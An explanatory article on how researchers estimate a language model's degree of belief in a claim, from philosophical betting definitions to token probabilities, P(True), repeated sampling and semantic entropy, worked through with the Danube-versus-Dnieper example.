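# Measuring how strongly a language model believes a proposition

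## Degrees of belief and the outputs of a language model

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers, statisticians and economists have long used the idea to describe people who must act without being sure of the facts. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user who knows how confident a model is can decide how far to rely on its answer, and an evaluator who accuses a model of lying has to show that it wrote something it did not believe. Researchers have to estimate a model's credence from its outputs, none of which is a direct measurement of it, and philosophers still dispute whether language models have credences at all.

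The invented examples all use the same true claim, "The Danube is longer than the Dnieper." None of their numbers come from a real model.

### Credence as the price of a bet

Suppose a ticket pays 1 unit if the Danube is longer than the Dnieper and nothing if it isn't. Someone with a credence of 0.8 values the ticket at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so they would buy it for anything less and sell it for anything more. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined credence as this fair price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) restates the definition with payments in utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome, because a dollar matters more to a pauper than to a billionaire, which would distort a price in money. Even then, a person may have no single fair price, may bet against their own opinion to mislead someone, or may dislike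 gambling.

Rational credences, on the standard view, obey the rules of probability. Three of them matter most for language models:

- Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
- The credences in a proposition and in its negation sum to 1. A credence of 0.8 that the Danube is longer requires 0.2 that it is not.
- Credences in mutually exclusive options add up. With 0.19 for "the Dnieper is longer" and 0.01 for "they are exactly equal", the credence that one or the other holds is 0.20.

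The usual argument for these rules is that breaking them costs money. Suppose someone values the Danube ticket at 0.8 and the opposite ticket at 0.3. They will pay 1.1 for the pair, which pays exactly 1 whatever the lengths of the rivers. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they call credences that avoid one coherent. People often break these rules, so breaking them does not by itself show that someone has no beliefs. Coherence also does not make a credence reasonable, since 0.3 and 0.7 are as coherent as 0.8 and 0.2.

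### A mental state or a pattern of choices

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two classical views of what the betting price shows about the person who names it. Mentalists take a credence to be a real psychological state that, together with desires, causes behaviour. Behaviourists take it to be a formal construct. On their view, having a credence of 0.8 means choosing consistently, in a way that a theorist can represent with the number 0.8.

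In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey looked for the kind of partial belief that helps cause action. He thought this notion had no precise meaning until someone specified how to measure it. He was still "no operationalist", as *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* puts it, because he did not reduce the belief to the procedure for measuring it.

The procedure itself starts from a proposition whose truth the person does not care about and to which they give a credence of one half. The test for one half is indifference between two gambles, "A if it is true, B if not" and "B if it is true, A if not", where the person prefers A to B. Such propositions let Ramsey compare differences in value between outcomes and so build a utility scale, *u*. Now suppose the person is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C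 otherwise. Their credence in X is then

$$P(X) = \frac{u(A) - u(C)}{u(B) - u(C)}$$

If B is worth 10, C is worth 0, and the person is indifferent between a certain 8 and the gamble on the Danube, their credence is 0.8. *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey's 1929 postscript, replaced his psychological interpretation of this number with one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

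In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage considers three ways to learn which of two events a person finds more probable: ask them, watch them choose, or ask what they would choose. Savage distrusted the first because a person's answer may have no bearing on anything they do besides talk. His example of the second is a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white, who is offered a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he finds it more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is.

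A choice between eggs gives only an ordering, and Savage needed further postulates to get numbers from it. The numbers come from comparing the event with the outcomes of another uncertain process, divided more and more finely. Four tosses of a coin that the person considers fair have 16 equally probable outcomes. If the person would rather stake a prize on the Danube than on any 12 of those outcomes, but would rather stake it on 13 of them than on the Danube, their credence lies between 12/16 and 13/16, or between 0.75 and about 0.81. Ten tosses narrow the interval to a width of less than a thousandth. Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities fits preferences that satisfy his postulates.

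Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean the mentalist kind. These researchers mostly cite written reports and repeated answers as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would ask for consistent choices. The difference matters when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a model writes that it is 95% sure about the Danube but accepts only bets that fit a credence of 0.7. A mentalist would treat the report and the bets as imperfect signs of the same state and might doubt either, while a behaviourist would conclude from the bets that the credence is 0.7.

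### How a model turns scores into text

A language model converts each token of its input (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) into a list of numbers. It updates these lists through successive layers that relate the tokens to one another, then outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. Researchers call these scores logits, though statisticians also use "logit" for the log-odds of a probability, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

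A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *k* has score *x<sub>k</sub>* and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user can usually change, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i} e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the order of the scores, and the division makes the results sum to 1. Suppose the prompt is "Is the Danube longer than the Dnieper?" and the only possible next tokens are "Yes", with a score of 3.0, and "No", with a score of 1.6. The probability of "Yes" is 0.80 at a temperature of 1, 0.94 at 0.5, and 0.67 at 2. With only two tokens, the log-odds of "Yes" are the difference between the scores divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the log-odds.

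Changing the temperature changes a model's output probabilities but not what the model has learned. Keeling and Street conclude that a probability taken at an arbitrary temperature cannot reliably indicate a credence. They suggest the temperature used during training, typically 1, as a non-arbitrary choice.

To write text, the model's software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole string is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "The" has probability 0.5 and "Danube" has probability 0.8 after "The", then "The Danube" has probability 0.4. Some sampling methods drop unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds *p*.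 Both can make a model's repeated answers agree more often than its original probabilities would predict.

### What post-training changes

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, so its probabilities approximate how such text continues. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) traces how each step affects the probabilities. Fine-tuning on example responses keeps the original objective but uses a different, selected body of text. Reinforcement learning changes the objective to rewarding individual outputs. A model collects the most reward by putting all its probability on the best output, although developers usually add a penalty for diverging too far from the earlier model.

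Suppose everything the model has learned supports a credence of 0.8 in the Danube claim. If it always answers "Yes", it has a 0.8 chance of being right. If it answers "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time, that chance falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1, even without new evidence about either river.

Experiments fit this reasoning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They grouped each model's sampled answers to a question by meaning and took the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, which means, for example, that they got about 70%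 of questions right when their confidence was 70%. Post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably well calibrated.

There is also a philosophical argument that post-trained models are better candidates for having beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the internal states of a purely pre-trained model are instead judged by how well they help predict text, and that human feedback which rewards truthfulness can make truth part of the standard. They then infer credences from the token probabilities. However, together with the calibration results, their argument raises the possibility that post-training brings a model closer to having beliefs while making its token probabilities a worse guide to them.

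### Many strings, one proposition

Even at the right temperature and before any post-training, a model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens rather than to propositions, which are the objects of credences. Many strings can express the same proposition. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", each with its own probability.

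Keeling and Street consider the obvious fixes for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the first token after the Danube question has these probabilities: "Yes" 0.50, "yes" 0.12, "Sure" 0.06, "No" 0.12, "no" 0.05, "Probably" 0.10, and 0.05 for irrelevant tokens. Using the probability of "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.50 but ignores the other ways of agreeing. Including them gives 0.68. But the denials sum to 0.17, so the two sums do not add up to 1. Dividing 0.68 by their total, 0.85, gives 0.80.

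The same distribution has now yielded three credences, and the third still ignores "Probably". Unlike the irrelevant tokens, "Probably" expresses an attitude to the claim, but there is no obvious way to combine a 10% chance of writing it with a 50% chance of writing "Yes". Rewording the question as "Is it true that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper?" may change all these numbers.

For longer answers, researchers sum over every string with the same meaning:

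$$P(\text{meaning } m) = \sum_{s\ \text{means}\ m} P(s)$$

Nobody can list all those strings, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the sum by drawing samples and having a second language model reduce each one to a short standard answer. This works well for "It's Paris" but gives no principled way to classify "probably Paris". Wagner and Abend raise this kind of case as an objection to the approach.

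Wagner and Abend also make a more fundamental objection: even a perfect sum over strings would measure what people write, and how often people write something does not match how often it is true. They cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green; writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend therefore prefer to have the model report a probability explicitly in its answer.

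### Belief, distortion and noise

A readout is any procedure that turns a model's outputs into a number offered as its credence. Researchers use four main kinds:

- Token probability is the probability the model gives to a particular next token, such as "Yes" after the Danube question.
- Answer frequency is the share of repeated, independently sampled answers that agree, such as 80 out of 100 that name the Danube.
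- Stated confidence is a probability or a phrase like "fairly sure" that the model writes when someone asks how certain it is.
- Choices are the bets or decisions the model accepts, from which a researcher infers the credence that would make sense of them; Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use a model's actions to test whether its stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind them.

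It is tempting to pick one readout and declare its result to be the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead treat the belief as an unobserved number that each output reflects imperfectly. In outline:

output = belief + distortion from the readout + random noise

The sum makes most sense in log-odds, where a simple distortion consists of a shift and a stretch. A credence of 0.8 in the Danube claim is odds of 4 to 1. A stretch that doubles the log-odds squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the readout returns 0.94. A temperature of 0.5 had the same effect in the two-token example. A shift, such as a constant bias against "Yes", might halve the odds to 2 to 1, so the readout returns 0.67. Noise adds further variation, as when the same question draws a stated confidence of 75%, then 85%, then 80%. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder give each prompt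 its own shift and stretch, and the noise is the randomness in each individual decision.

Averaging a thousand replies removes nearly all the noise but none of the distortion. We also can't detect distortion from a single readout, because a steady 0.94 could be a credence of 0.94 reported accurately or a credence of 0.8 stretched. Smolin and Wilder therefore gave each model 16 different prompts about every case they studied. They still had to fix the scale by assumption, so they assumed that the model's stated probability equals its belief on average. If all 16 answers reflect one underlying number, an estimate of it from some of them should predict the rest, and otherwise the prediction will fail.

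## Estimating credence from token probabilities

The method that uses the least compute needs one run of the model and no sampling. A researcher presents the claim to the model, reads the probabilities of the possible next tokens and turns two of them into a number between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which tokens count as an answer and what their probabilities represent.

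### Reading "True" and "False"

For the Danube claim, the procedure has three steps:

1. Write a prompt that ends where the verdict should begin, such as "The Danube is longer than the Dnieper. True or False? Answer:".
2. Run the model once and read the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token.
3. Divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the two.

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

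If "True" has probability 0.56 and "False" has 0.14, the estimated credence in the proposition is 0.56/0.70 = 0.80. Dividing by their sum preserves the 4 to 1 odds between the two tokens and discards the 0.30 on all other tokens.

That 0.30 may belong to synonyms, hedges and irrelevant tokens, as in the earlier "Yes" or "No" example, or to the first word of a longer sentence, such as "The". The estimate would be 0.86 if all of it led to agreement and 0.56 if all of it led to disagreement. Normalising amounts to assuming that it would split 4 to 1, like the rest.

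Researchers can reduce the missing mass by counting more spellings. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B yes-or-no questions. They added up the probabilities of all versions of "yes" and "no" among the 100 most likely tokens, ignoring spaces and capitals, and recorded the total before normalising. The median total was 0.968, but almost 30% of totals fell below 0.8 for questions of the form "is the label either X or Y?", so the total is worth recording for each form of question.

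In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that the total probability a model puts on the answer letters mostly reflects whether it has recognised that it should reply with a letter. They had started from the hypothesis that missing mass reflects doubt about the answers. They set the same multiple-choice questions in four layouts. Between two of these layouts, the average probability on the four answer letters fell from 0.99 to 0.36 for models post-trained to follow instructions, but rose from 0.24 to 0.59 for base models. Doubt about the answers can't explain these changes, because the questions were the same. Normalising made the estimates better calibrated.

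Normalising can amplify errors in the raw probabilities when the answers cover little of the probability mass. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) proves that if the raw probabilities contain a total error of *e* and the answers cover at least *m* of the mass, the normalised probabilities are off by at most 2*e*/*m* in total. With an error of 0.03, the bound is 0.075 when the answers cover 0.80 of the mass and 0.30 when they cover 0.20.

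A variant puts the claim and its negation into one prompt as options A and B and normalises over the two letters. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, found this more useful for their reasoning tasks than separate true-or-false questions. They describe the result as the model's relative preference between two statements, which is weaker than a probability that one of them is true, and they warn that 0.9 for one claim need not carry the same weight as 0.9 for another. (Asking about the negation in a prompt of its own raises a further problem, since the two estimates may not sum to 1.)

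### String probability, mean token probability and P(True)

Suppose a model answers "Which is longer, the Danube or the Dnieper?" with "The Danube is longer", and its four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Papers derive three quite different numbers from an answer like this and call all three "confidence".

The string probability is the product of the token probabilities, 0.32. It is the probability of this exact wording, and it shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a string probability of about 0.05. Müller and colleagues tested a method that multiplies the confidence scores of all the tokens in an answer. They used sets of answers with average lengths from 286 to 2,403 tokens, and the product fell towards zero for both right and wrong answers.

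The mean token probability is 0.78. It doesn't shrink with length, but it gives "is" as much weight as "Danube", the only one of the four tokens that answers the question. A long answer can therefore score highly because its grammar is predictable, even if the model gave a low probability to the one word that answers the question.

The third number is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option when a second prompt shows it the question with its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and called it P(True). The calculation is the same as in the previous section, but applied to an answer the model itself produced. P(True) is the best candidate for a credence because it is the only one of the three numbers that concerns the proposition rather than the wording.

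P(True) also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight chat models the same questions and candidate answers, and varied only whether the answer appeared in the assistant's turn or the user's. P(True) was on average 0.16 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and the gap ranged from 0.07 to 0.31 across models. The proposition and the evidence were identical in both cases, so at most one of the two numbers can be the model's credence. Moving the answer into the user's turn requires nothing beyond the second prompt and improved calibration on average, so it is a sensible default, but this doesn't prove that the lower number is the model's credence.

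### Four ways the reading goes wrong

When an answer can be worded in several ways, its probability is split among those wordings, so a rival answer with only one common wording can rank first. Holtzman and colleagues described this in 2021 as competition between surface forms. The simplest correction is to fix the permitted answers in advance. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, did this with GPT-4o, asking only whether a news item was positive or negative for a company's share price. This method requires a question with a short list of answers, and the model must output one of them even if it would otherwise have output "neither".

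**Option letters and positions.** Models tend to favour certain option letters or list positions regardless of the options' content. Suppose a model's credence in the Danube claim is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and that being listed first doubles an option's odds. The measured odds are then 8 to 1 (0.89) if "Danube" is option A and 2 to 1 (0.67) if it is option B. Averaging the two log-odds recovers 4 to 1, but this requires a second run and works only if the bias is the same size in both orders. The number of possible orders also grows quickly with more options. In their tests of long answers, Müller and colleagues avoided the list by asking about each of four options separately. This took four prompts per question and produced four estimates that need not add up to 1.

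**Misleading first tokens.** Chat models often open with "Sure" or "Certainly", and the first token can even suggest the opposite of the model's answer. For example, a reply that begins "No" may continue "No doubt about it, the Danube is longer." Researchers can end the prompt with "Answer:" or have the software forbid every token except the permitted answers. In Müller and colleagues' tests, forbidding tokens and raising the limit on reasoning length together cut one Qwen3 reasoning model's unusable answers from 6,242 to 58 out of 25,316. But a forced answer is always in the right format, even when the model has failed to follow the question. It is therefore worth recording the total probability of the permitted answers before forcing one, along with a sample of complete replies to compare with the first token.

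**Hidden probabilities.** Some companies that sell access to closed models return no token probabilities, and others return only the largest few. As Dixon points out, a token missing from the list has an unknown probability, so researchers shouldn't record it as zero, but they can bound it. If "True" has 0.56, "False" is absent and the least likely token on the list has 0.002, then "False" has at most 0.002 and the normalised estimate for "True" is at least 0.996. With no list at all, researchers have to switch to a different readout. They can sample many answers, which costs more, or ask the model to state its confidence, which Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) note in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* is possible even for such models.

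### From phrases to meanings

Dixon's recent paper tries to correct for probability being split among phrases that mean the same thing. Before any testing, the method lists possible states of the world and assigns phrases to each. In his example, a model reading a patient's record gives 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", both assigned to "urgent". A reworded prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40, which changes the most likely phrase but leaves the total for "urgent" at 0.60. Phrases that match no state go into a separate category, and a large total there serves as a warning. Finally, the method fits a formula that converts the grouped probabilities, on a log-odds scale, into the probabilities that the evidence supports.

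To test this, Dixon built 520 scenarios with three possible states, in which the evidence determined the correct probabilities exactly. Two small OpenAI models read each scenario five times. He fitted the formula on 240 scenarios and kept 100 for the final test. In that test, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the estimated and correct distributions, which is 0 when they match, averaged about 0.04 for both models. Regions designed to contain the correct distribution 90% of the time did so in 94% of cases for one model and 90% for the other.

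The raw probabilities did much worse. Their spread had almost no correlation with the uncertainty left by the evidence (about −0.001), compared with 0.74 after fitting. Dixon set a small margin for change in advance, and the estimates stayed within it in 94% and 100% of cases when he reworded the prompt. These figures fell to 71% and 81% when he placed the evidence before the definitions of the states. Variation between repeated readings accounted for less than 2% of the squared error, so nearly all of it was systematic error that more readings would not remove.

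This is limited evidence about credence for two reasons. First, the models in the controlled test chose among three short codes that together had practically all the probability, so the experiment tested the fitted formula far more than the grouping of synonyms. Second, and more importantly, Dixon fitted the formula to the correct answers. If a model regularly gives 0.9 where the evidence supports 0.7, the formula will return 0.7, whether the model's credence was 0.7 and its output distorted it or its credence really was 0.9. Dixon says that his target is not an inner belief. The method improves a language model's estimates of the state of the world, but it can remove errors that a measure of the model's credence should capture.

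### Base models and chat models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answer letters were well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes this as the usual pattern, even where post-training raises accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models are often well calibrated. If a base model put 0.7 on answers that were right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its error at predicting text, and a long training run should make such an easy improvement. Training on preferences between replies does not reward calibration in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, measuring its confidence in an answer by that answer's share of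 the samples. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences.

A chat model differs from its base model in both its training and its prompt format, which marks user and assistant turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of the two by running each post-trained model with and without the chat format. They sorted the probabilities of all answer options into ten bands and averaged the gap between each band's mean probability and its share of correct options. Across six pairs of models, the average gap was 0.06 for base models, 0.19 for post-trained models without the chat format and 0.22 with it. Most of the increase therefore comes from the training. The gap varied widely between models; in the chat format, it was 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.42 for the 4-billion-parameter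 Gemma 3.

Müller and colleagues found that many post-trained models, with Mistral's as an exception, put nearly all the probability on one letter, question after question. They call this polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence. On their account, a polarised model's scores can no longer separate good answers from bad. A researcher can correct a model that assigns 0.9 when it should assign 0.7 by fitting a rescaling to known outcomes, but no rescaling can separate answers that all have the same score.

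Small differences between a chat model's token probabilities can carry information even where the probabilities are close to 1 and useless as credences. Chen and colleagues expected GPT-4o's probabilities to be too concentrated, so they used only their order. They ranked the model's classifications of 100,000 news items by token probability and checked them against the same day's share prices. The top fifth were right 64.7% of the time and the bottom fifth about 51%, barely better than chance.

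The post-training method also affects how well a model's confidence predicts whether it will be correct. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, one was rewarded for correct final answers, and one was trained to match the stronger model's token probabilities on the copy's own attempts. They measured confidence by how sharply the next-token probabilities peaked. They then calculated how often a model's confidence before any reasoning was higher on a problem it went on to solve than on one it failed, where 50% is chance. The result was 59% for the original model, 53% for the copy trained by imitation, 64% for the copy trained to match probabilities, and 32% for the copy trained with rewards, which tended to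 be more confident on the problems it failed.

Averaging the same measure over the finished reasoning reversed the ranking. When Li, Du and colleagues took a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of each model's attempts, instead of all attempts, the rewarded copy's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%, while that of the other two fell by about five points each. A claim that post-training "harms confidence" is hard to assess without knowing which training was used and at which token confidence was measured.

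### Why the answer is nearly certain once the reasoning is written

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer. This text usually contains the conclusion, and it is part of the model's input when it produces the answer token. The token's probability therefore mostly measures whether the answer follows from that text. If the reasoning ends "so the Danube is longer", the probability of "True" will be close to 1 even if the steps were shaky.

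*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme case of the effect in models that take images as well as text. A model reasoned and answered, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier attempts still in its context. The first answer had a probability visibly below 1. After one more round, the probability was almost exactly 1, although the model had received no new evidence.

*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore recommends ignoring the answer and scoring only the reasoning tokens. These are easy to separate because reasoning models mark where their reasoning ends, but the score is still a mean over many words and has the weaknesses described above. Reading the answer's probability partway through the reasoning does not reliably give a moderate number either. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the probability usually jumps from its starting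 level to its final level at a single sentence, often well before the reasoning ends.

Müller and colleagues found collapsed probabilities in OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out and were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it because the developers do not disclose the details.

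Where the collapse does occur, the uncertainty has moved from the answer token to the choice of reasoning. If *q* is the question, *r* a possible train of thought and *a* the answer, then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose 80% of a model's possible trains of thought favour the Danube, after which the model gives "True" a probability of 0.99. The other 20% favour the Dnieper, after which it gives "True" a probability of 0.01. The average probability of "True" is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79. Any single run will show 0.99 or 0.01, so a researcher has to run the model many times to estimate the average.

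## Estimating credence from repeated answers

A researcher can estimate a model's credence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. This works on closed models that return no token probabilities, and on models that reason at length before they answer. It requires a full generation each time and a way to decide which answers mean the same thing.

### Counting the answers

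The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the question *k* times at a fixed temperature, each time in a fresh context, so that no answer can influence the next.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Divide the size of each group by *k*.

If 17 of 20 answers name the Danube as the longer river, the answer frequency for the Danube claim is 17/20, or 0.85.

Some papers measure a model's confidence in whatever it answers, rather than in a claim chosen beforehand. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses the largest group's share of the answers. In small samples, this share is biased upwards, because the largest group is large partly by luck. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the larger group's share in a sample of ten averages 0.62. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) avoids the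 bias by fixing one answer first and counting how many of the others agree with it. Müller and colleagues also leave out the answer they are scoring, which would give each of the 17 Danube answers a score of 16/19, or 0.84.

A frequency of 0.85 from 20 answers is itself uncertain. The textbook margin of error gives a 95% interval that extends above 1, so the Wilson interval is a better choice. For an observed share *p̂* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

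$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2k} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{k} + \frac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{k}}$$

For 17 out of 20, the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with an underlying share of 0.84. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Halving the interval's width therefore takes about four times as many answers. Even 170 out of 200 gives an interval from 0.79 to 0.89.

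Researchers often settle for ten samples. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number from 5 to 25 for a Llama model. The model's estimates ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well throughout, and the gains in calibration levelled off after roughly ten samples. But these results are averages over a set of questions. For a single question, ten identical answers give an interval from 0.72 to 1, which is too wide for most claims about what a model believes.

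### Grouping by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups answers using a small model trained to judge whether one text entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. The small model receives the question along with each answer, because an answer such as "The Danube" is not a claim on its own. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found the grouping accurate in 92.7% of cases on one question set and 95.5% on another.

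The alternative is to have a general-purpose language model group the answers. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give the model one answer at a time, along with a running list of short labels. The model must pick a label for the answer or add a new one, without checking whether the answer is right. Grouping twenty answers this way takes 20 calls, whereas comparing every pair would take 190. The drawback is that the labels created for the first few answers affect how the rest are grouped.

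Errors in grouping the answers change the estimate directly. Suppose three of the 17 Danube answers add "at about 2,850 km". They entail the plain answer, but the plain answer doesn't entail them, so a strict judge puts them in a separate group and the frequency drops from 0.85 to 0.70. If the judge instead puts one of the three Dnieper answers in the Danube group, the frequency rises to 0.90. Drawing more samples doesn't correct either mistake. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in which the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so treated a model as uncertain about when a television service launched. Whether those two answers belong in the same group depends on what the questioner wanted to know.

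Researchers must also decide how to count refusals. Matta and colleagues drop refusals and answers cut off by the length limit, then divide by the number of answers that remain. With 12 answers for the Danube, 3 for the Dnieper and 5 "I don't know" answers, this gives 12/15, or 0.80, whereas dividing by all 20 would give 0.60. Like normalising token probabilities, this method assumes that the missing share would have split like the rest, although "I don't know" is surely some evidence of a credence nearer one half. A researcher should report the refusal rate next to the frequency, because a model that scores 0.80 with no refusals behaves differently from one that scores 0.80 with 25% refusals.

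Long answers contain many claims, so two sampled answers may agree on some and disagree on others. For short biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues extracted individual factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This makes it possible to count short answers instead of comparing long texts, but it relies on a model to write suitable questions.

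### Semantic entropy

The share of answers in one group does not reflect how the other answers are distributed. For example, the Danube is again the right answer to the open question "What is Europe's second-longest river?" A model might answer "the Danube" 60% of the time and "the Dnieper" 40% of the time, or "the Danube" 60% of the time and each of four other rivers 10% of the time. The Danube's share is 0.6 in both cases, but the model's answers vary much more in the second.

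Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to measure this spread. If *P(c)* is the probability of a meaning *c*, then

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\log P(c)$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers spread across different meanings. With natural logarithms, it is 0.67 for the first model and 1.23 for the second. *P(c)* can be calculated from token probabilities, summed within each group. The "discrete" version, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed for closed models, uses each group's share of the answers instead.

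Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, not credence in a particular answer. It is the same whether the model gives "the Dnieper" 60% and "the Danube" 40% or the reverse. When there are only two possible answers, it provides no information beyond the larger share.

Semantic entropy had early success in detecting errors. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 30 combinations of question sets and models, including Llama 2 and Falcon. A randomly chosen right answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed over exact wordings and 70% for a version of P(True). They aimed to detect what they called confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, and said the method would not help with errors a model makes consistently.

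Later work has confirmed that limit. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples, on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives a theoretical reason: semantic entropy measures the spread of answers under one given set of weights and omits uncertainty about whether those weights are right. Researchers still widely use semantic entropy as a baseline, but a low value shows only that the model's answers agree.

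### The sampling-faithfulness assumption

To read 0.85 as a credence, we must assume that, at the temperature used, the probability that a model generates an answer equals its credence that the answer is correct. Most papers leave this assumption unstated. Matta and colleagues call it sampling faithfulness, and point out that a credence expresses uncertainty about the world, whereas answers vary because the software draws tokens at random.

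An agent that is 70% sure that the Danube is longer and always gives its best answer will name the Danube 100 times out of 100, so its answer frequency is 1. This is rational, because an agent that varied its answers in proportion to its credence would be right less often. Sampling faithfulness therefore requires an agent to answer in a way that lowers its score, and reinforcement learning on correct answers trains models not to do that.

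A model's answers can also vary when it has no doubt. A model asked to name a river longer than the Dnieper might say "the Danube" half the time and "the Volga" the other half while being certain that both are longer. Matta and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every question has exactly one correct answer, so the method needs questions that meet this condition.

### Temperature and truncation

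Keeling and Street also apply their objection about temperature to answer frequencies. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives "Danube" a probability of 0.80 and another single-token answer 0.20. About 94 of 100 answers will be "Danube" at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 67 at a temperature of 2. Sampling faithfulness can therefore hold for this split at one temperature at most.

Truncation can have a larger effect. Top-*p* sampling with a threshold of 0.75 keeps only "Danube", whose probability of 0.80 exceeds the threshold, so all 100 answers are the same.

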